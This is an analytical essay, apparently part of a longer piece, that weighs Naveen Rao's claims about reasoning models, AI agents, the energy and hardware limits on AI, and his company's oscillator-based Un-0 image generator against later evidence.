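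A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers pretrain it on text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then use what Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each answer or runs the code. In one common method, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward. If right attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and four of 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, each right attempt then scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Over many rounds, the model picks up habits such as checking its work and abandoning a bad approach, because they lead to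 more rewards.

Rao knew in November 2024 that developers already used reinforcement learning, but called it "kind of a weak version". The growth of reinforcement learning since then supports him. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka contrasted the muted response to GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4, which were not reasoning models, with the gains of OpenAI's o3, which used ten times as much training computation as o1. Reasoning had become a normal feature of leading models by July 2026, according to an update from Turing Post (2025).

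Reasoning models also count against his doubts about LLMs. The programmer antirez points out that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has the same basic structure as an ordinary LLM. He adds that a project called S1 needed only about 1,000 examples to get a model to reason through hard mathematical problems. That is too few to teach mathematics from scratch, so the model must have already learned most of what it needed by predicting text.

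Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems with a large number of attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Reinforcement learning can make the model solve that problem reliably without giving it any new ability. Lambert objected, The Decoder reports, that the training covered only two narrow sets of mathematics problems, which can't show the limits of reinforcement learning at full scale.

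So reasoning models show that Rao was right to call for trial and error, but they weaken his claim that the field needed a different foundation. They also make his description of LLMs less accurate. In pretraining, a model should give a common mistake a high probability, because people often make it. Reinforcement learning lowers that probability, because the mistake earns no reward. The network still produces probabilities for the next token, but they are now used to choose what to do rather than to estimate what a person would write.

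Rao does not appear to have given a direct verdict on reasoning models in his talks or posts on X since 2025. In August 2025 he was still urging developers to move beyond brute-force scaling, and The New Stack quotes him as saying "life is a learning machine". He has since started building analog hardware, which he thinks may also be relevant to causality. Today's reinforcement learning falls short of his standard in one respect, because developers usually fix a model's parameters before people use it, whereas animals learn as they act.

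### His predictions about agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on the results. In November 2024 the podcast's host asked Rao whether Salesforce, a business software company, was right to hire 1,000 people to sell agents. Rao said no, because an agent that really worked would need little selling. He predicted "a big disillusionment in the next two years" and then a slow recovery, with agents becoming very useful in three or four years (late 2027 to late 2028). For 2025 he expected helpers inside spreadsheets and databases that followed instructions without thinking for themselves.

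In April 2025 he told Buntz that the AI agents of the time were "RPA on steroids". Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that automates fixed office routines, such as copying figures from invoices into accounts. Rao compared agents to self-driving cars, which had proved much harder than early projections suggested but still had value. NTT Research's *Fireside Chat Keynote with Naveen Rao* (2025), a summary of his talk at the same event, reports that he thought truly autonomous agents were years away, although he expected major advances in reliability and self-learning soon.

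Disillusionment did arrive within his two years. In an episode recorded in January 2026, Wiblin (2026) says OpenAI's first reasoning models led many people to expect AGI soon, but opinion reversed so much in the second half of 2025 that forecasts became longer than before. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) reflected this shift that October. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that a "Decade of Agents" was more realistic than quick success.

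Models have improved at recovering from mistakes faster than Rao expected, at least in programming. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and the task length that the best models could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about seven hours by December 2026. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept pace with the trend.

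Rao's phrase fairly described many office products in April 2025, but it doesn't fit software that plans and completes a day's programming. Progress has been slower in other kinds of work. Swyx, a host of Latent Space, called 2025 the year of coding agents and said that in 2026 they were spreading to everything else. Rao's dates of 2027 and 2028 may still be about right for ordinary office work.

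### Which of the missing abilities machines now have

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast algorithm can do it. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

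A proof on this scale requires choosing and proving many intermediate results, which is strong evidence that machines can set sub-goals. It also makes it hard to believe that AI systems can only retrieve arguments that people have already written. But mathematics is a poor test of causal understanding, because nobody can intervene to change a mathematical fact and observe the effects. Proof by contradiction resembles counterfactual reasoning only in that it supposes something false and follows the consequences.

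ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what Rao had in mind. It places an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the agent has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra explored each environment, built a model of it and used that model to plan, which is causal learning on a small scale. Agents use the same skill in long programming tasks when they change one line, rerun the program and check whether the fault is gone. Success at these tasks does not show that a machine could work out the causes of a disease, where experiments are slow and many causes are hidden.

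Agents also have part of what Rao meant by intention, because they pursue a goal for hours and change course when blocked. But a person usually sets the goal, and Rao said of simple office agents that "it's not thinking on its own". The proofs and programming tasks don't show a machine forming its own goals.

The clearest gap is in lasting learning. Astra scored far lower when the set-up discarded its earlier reasoning, which suggests how much it depends on what is in its context. Its parameters stayed the same in both cases. Written notes can preserve some lessons, and StationLM mentions that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used LLMs with memory updates to solve problems about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once.

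Developers can make lessons permanent by retraining a model. Databricks' *Custom Models at Scale* describes using reinforcement learning on a company's own data to build, within weeks, models that can beat general-purpose ones at particular agent tasks. But the speaker, Jonathan Frankle, who came to Databricks from Rao's MosaicML, attributes 90% of success to the quality of the data, which engineers have to prepare before training starts. A new employee can avoid repeating Monday's mistake on Tuesday without anyone arranging a training run, and none of these results shows a machine learning from its work in that way.

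## Energy and hardware as limits on AI

Rao thinks the AI industry will run out of electricity before it runs out of money. In a discussion that Sourcery published in February 2026, he asked where anyone would get the power for a trillion dollars' worth of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. "None of this is physically realizable," he said.

Rao's benchmark is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, all eight billion human brains use about 160 gigawatts (GW). Rao concludes that physics must allow far more efficient machines than today's, and that the inefficiency comes from how engineers build computers.

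The brain proves that such efficiency is possible, but comparing its 20 watts with the megawatts of an AI cluster exaggerates the gap, because many people share what the cluster produces. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* cites an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the training used as much energy as about 370 brains do in that time. Shared among a million users, however, that is 1.3 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than three days. Running the model takes additional energy, and GPT-3 could do much less than a 20-year-old.

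### The power needed for a trillion dollars of chips

Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A trillion dollars would buy 25 million of them, and they would need 50 gigawatts. These are round assumptions, and the power needed would be 25 gigawatts at $60,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 67 gigawatts at $30,000 and 2 kilowatts.

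American data centres use about 4% of the country's electricity, according to the summary of Rao and Bornstein's conversation. The United States generates roughly 500 GW on average, so its data centres use about 20 GW. Putting all 50 GW of new chips there would more than triple that figure. The proportional increase would be smaller worldwide. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres worldwide will use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of 2026, or about 114 GW on average. That projection is probably too high, so the new chips would add at least 40% to the world total.

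This is a huge amount of electricity, but producing it is physically possible. Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led the investment in Rao's company, writes in *Investing in Unconventional* that new data centres of more than 1 GW have become routine. Fifty data centres of that size would be enough. The Next Web reports that American utilities plan to spend nearly $1.5 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, largely because of demand from AI.

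The harder problem is time, because a company can order chips much faster than a utility can build power stations and transmission lines, and the chips lose value while they sit unused. Rao's milder statement, that power will be the fundamental limit "in the next few years", is therefore easier to defend than his claim that the plans are physically impossible.

### Falling costs and rising demand

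Rao told Buntz in April 2025 that AI costs were falling fourfold each year, which seems to conflict with the idea that energy and hardware limit AI. He compared this fall with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He said Moore's law was an improvement of roughly 40% a year, while the improvement in AI costs was "400%—ten times faster".

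The comparison is wrong. A fourfold improvement is an increase of 300%, and dividing one percentage by the other ignores compounding. The right comparison is between the logarithms of the yearly factors:

ln 4 / ln 1.4 ≈ 4.1

AI costs were therefore falling about as much in one year as they would in four under Moore's law.

Energy can still run short as AI gets cheaper if the lower cost leads people to use it more. If the energy per task falls to a quarter in a year while the number of tasks grows fivefold, total consumption rises by 25%. Tasks can also become more demanding. Kate Soule of IBM pointed out on the November 2024 podcast that a model can produce several answers to a question and choose the best, so a request might cost ten times as much and still be worth it. Reasoning models have since used this kind of extra computation heavily.

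The computer scientist John Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, says demand for computation is growing fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPU performance. If each GPU becomes twice as fast every year while demand quadruples, the number of GPUs has to double, and so does power consumption unless each chip draws less. Five years of doubling would multiply consumption by 32, and no power grid could keep up with that growth for long.

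Rao is right that cheaper AI does not remove the energy limit. But demand does not have to follow this path. If electricity becomes scarce, its price rises, and developers have more reason to economise. Magic matched a leading Chinese base model with about one-fiftieth of the computation, which suggests that better software could still save a lot more.

### A million GPUs

In the November 2024 podcast, the host asked whether a cluster of a million GPUs would open within three years, and all three guests doubted it. According to Learning Library's transcript, Rao called it "unlikely" because companies would reset their expectations about return on investment, which would bring "a little more rationality" to construction. By 2026, he was naming electricity as a harder limit than money.

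Rao's deadline is November 2027. A million GPUs at 2 kilowatts each need about 2 GW, so a 1 GW data centre can hold half a million. In December 2025, a16z described sites larger than 1 GW as routine, so "unlikely" now looks too pessimistic. The result may depend on how people count, because companies can spread a cluster over several sites or fill it with other AI chips, such as Google's, instead of GPUs.

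### "Games" in the financing

Rao is less worried about the investment boom than his remarks on power might suggest. AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers have become one another's customers, suppliers and investors, which can make demand look larger than it is. "There are some games definitely being played," he told Sourcery. But he thinks the demand will come, and recalled that the "crazy shenanigans" of the early 2000s produced some of the biggest businesses in the world.

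A speaker on the 2024 podcast, probably Rao, made the same comparison in more detail. After the crash of 2000, people thought telecommunications companies had built too much network capacity. He said the surplus lasted two or three years, until demand caught up, and that in the long run the companies had built too little. He expected data centres to follow the same pattern, with a wave of articles about a burst bubble and then a recovery.

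A presenter introducing two a16z partners, in a conversation that first aired on Latent Space, described a four-year surplus of fibre-optic cable. The presenter said this time is different because there are "no dark GPUs", meaning that customers are using all the computing power that companies build. That is encouraging for Rao's view, although a16z has invested heavily in the boom, including in his company.

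The comparison with 2000 is less reassuring for investors than for everyone else, because demand could arrive as Rao expects and still come too late for the people who paid for the first chips. Fibre left unused for three years still worked as well as new fibre, but a GPU left idle that long would have to compete with new ones 2.7 times as good, even if chips improved by only Rao's 40% a year.

### Letting physics do the computing

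Rao's proposed solution is to change the chip. He told Buntz that a GPU is "horribly inefficient" and that its basic operations are poorly suited to AI. His example was "all-reduce", a step in which many chips combine the adjustments each has calculated so that their copies of a model stay identical. He said that brains do nothing like that and use approximations instead.

He also thinks digital chips waste most of what silicon can do. A digital circuit treats a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, and ignores the values in between. This makes its results exact, but multiplying two numbers takes hundreds of transistors or more. An analog circuit uses the in-between values. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, so a single resistor can multiply, and currents that flow into the same wire add together. Most of a neural network's computation is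 multiplication and addition.

The drawback of analog computing is noise. If a voltage drifts by 1%, so does the answer, which is why digital computers replaced analog ones. In *Investing in Unconventional*, the investors argue that AI should suit a less exact machine because AI models are probabilistic and the chips that run them are not. This argument is only partly convincing. Neural networks do tolerate some imprecision, and developers already save energy by storing parameters at lower precision. But an LLM calculates the probability of each word, and random errors in the circuit would not make that calculation more accurate.

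Unconventional AI wants to go further than analog multiplication. In the company's slides, *The next substrate for intelligence*, Krishnamoorthy describes a "hardware lottery" in which researchers build models out of matrix multiplication because current chips do it well, and chipmakers optimise for matrix multiplication because researchers use it. To escape this circle, the company has to design new models along with its new chips.

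### How Un-0 makes a picture

The first such model, Un-0, came out in June 2026. It generates images with coupled oscillators, devices that repeat a cycle at a regular rate, like metronomes. Each oscillator has a phase, the angle that shows how far through its cycle it is. In the standard Kuramoto model, which gives Un-0 its basic mechanism, the phases change according to this equation:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

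Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator j pulls on it. If two oscillators have natural speeds that differ by 1 radian per second and each pulls on the other with strength 1, they settle into the same rhythm, with the faster one 30 degrees ahead. At strength 0.4, the pull is too weak for them to lock together. The strengths of the connections determine which pattern of angles the system settles into, and a pattern of angles can stand for a picture.

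Un-0 starts with most of its oscillators at random angles. A smaller group is set to angles that represent the kind of image the user wants, such as a shoe or a train, and pulls the others towards a suitable pattern. The system then records all the angles, and a decoder turns them into coloured pixels. An ordinary image generator starts from random static and typically runs a neural network 20 to 50 times to remove it. In a physical version of Un-0, the oscillators' movement would replace those repeated runs.

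That physical version did not exist when the company released the model. Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, explains that Un-0 uses simulated oscillators, from 1,024 in the smallest of its six versions to 16,384 in the largest. The company measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, with lower scores being better.

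| Test | Oscillators | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 1,024 | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 4,096 | 8.76 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) | 6,656 | 8.41 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) | 16,384 | 6.74 |

The Next Web described the results as comparable to those of leading generators such as Stable Diffusion. The company was more modest. Live Science quotes it as saying that Un-0 matches where today's leading methods began, and that conventional generators still produce better images with fewer parameters. Paper Notes' *Kuramoto Orientation Diffusion Models* lists a score of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 for a standard digital model, although scores from different studies are only roughly comparable.

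Adding oscillators improves Un-0's results, but quadrupling their number lowered its CIFAR-10 score by only a fifth (lower is better). At that rate, it would need about two million oscillators to reach a score of 3.17. Two data points cannot establish a trend, and better algorithms may close the gap with fewer oscillators. But so far, the new approach also shows the diminishing returns from size that Rao criticises in LLMs.

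### The thousandfold saving

The company's goal is to make AI 1,000 times as energy-efficient within five years. Un-0 provides no measurement of that saving, because it simulates oscillators on an ordinary computer, which uses ordinary amounts of power. AIP's *Hybrid convolutional neural network yields energy-efficient approach with analog first layer* (2026) offers some support for the goal. It describes an image-recognition network whose first layer consists of oscillators. The network performed comparably to leading GPU-based networks while using thousands of times less energy.

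The parts of a machine that don't improve limit how efficient the whole can become. Suppose that oscillators take over the work that uses 90% of the energy and do it 1,000 times as efficiently. The other 10% stays the same, so the machine becomes only about ten times as efficient. To make the whole machine 1,000 times as efficient, the company has to eliminate nearly all the digital work, including decoding, memory and communication between chips.

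Connections are a particular difficulty, because linking every one of 16,384 oscillators to every other would take 134 million of them. If they didn't fit on the chip, it would have to fetch their strengths from memory, and moving data is one of the main things analog designs are meant to avoid. A commenter on Hacker News raised the related problem that analog machines are hard to reconfigure for general use. Un-0 makes small pictures, and running a large language model or an agent would be a much harder test.

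Rao said in 2025 that AI costs were falling by a factor of four each year. If that rate continued, they would fall about a thousandfold by the company's five-year deadline, even without oscillators. Cost is not the same as energy, and the trend may slow. But new hardware will have to compete with the GPUs and software of 2030, and it must offer a large saving beyond theirs to justify the switch.

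Rao's team has moved faster than he planned when he allowed three years for research and five to develop a product. By October 2026 the company had developed its first test chip and nearly finished its second, according to KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. It was buying NeuReality to gain about 40 people with experience of finishing products. Rao credited AI tools with speeding up the work. He calls AI's near-term prospects overhyped, but he seems to have underestimated how much it would help his own team. A test chip is a long way from a product, and KSL's article gives no energy measurements.

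### His commercial interest

Rao has a large financial stake in the energy argument. Unconventional AI raised $475 million, including $10 million of his own, at a valuation of $4.5 billion, and it plans to sell computing power from its own chips. He guesses that reaching a first product will take about $1.5 billion, so he will probably have to persuade investors again. He has also often spoken to friendly audiences. Bornstein, who interviewed him in December 2025, works for a16z, one of his backers, and the Sourcery discussion took place at Playground Global, another backer.

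But Rao didn't invent the argument to raise money. He criticised GPUs to Buntz in April 2025, while he still worked for Databricks, whose AI business relied on them, and he had built a competing chip at Nervana a decade earlier. Hennessy's warning about power and cost is also independent of Rao's company. The evidence for the problem is therefore better than the evidence for his solution, and a power shortage would give customers just as much reason to buy more efficient GPUs or use smaller models as to buy oscillators.

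### Cheaper or more intelligent?

Even if the chips deliver the whole saving, they will not necessarily make AI more intelligent, though Rao seems to hope they will. a16z's description of the December 2025 interview links AGI to "the physics of causality", and his remarks to Sourcery suggest a possible link. He said that every physical thing "has dynamics, has time associated with the physics", and that computing has not made use of this. Causes come before their effects, so a machine whose operation unfolds in time might represent cause and effect more naturally than one that processes a fixed list of numbers.

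The order of events alone does not reveal their causes, though. Roosters crow before sunrise without causing it. An oscillator chip would have to learn causes from experiments or from what people have written, just as an LLM does.

Un-0 shows why oscillator hardware is unlikely to be what AI is missing. It generates its images on ordinary digital computers, which can simulate the oscillators as closely as anyone needs. A GPU could therefore do any causal reasoning the oscillators could, only more slowly and at greater expense.

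Expense can matter a great deal, however, because Rao wants machines to learn by trial and error, which takes an enormous number of trials, as it did for AlphaZero. Computing that used a thousandth as much energy would make such training affordable for many more tasks. It might also let a machine keep adjusting itself while it works, as animals do, though Un-0 does not do this.

Rao says scaling is not enough, but the same chips would help anyone who wanted to build a larger language model. If he succeeds, he will have removed one of the main obstacles to scaling.
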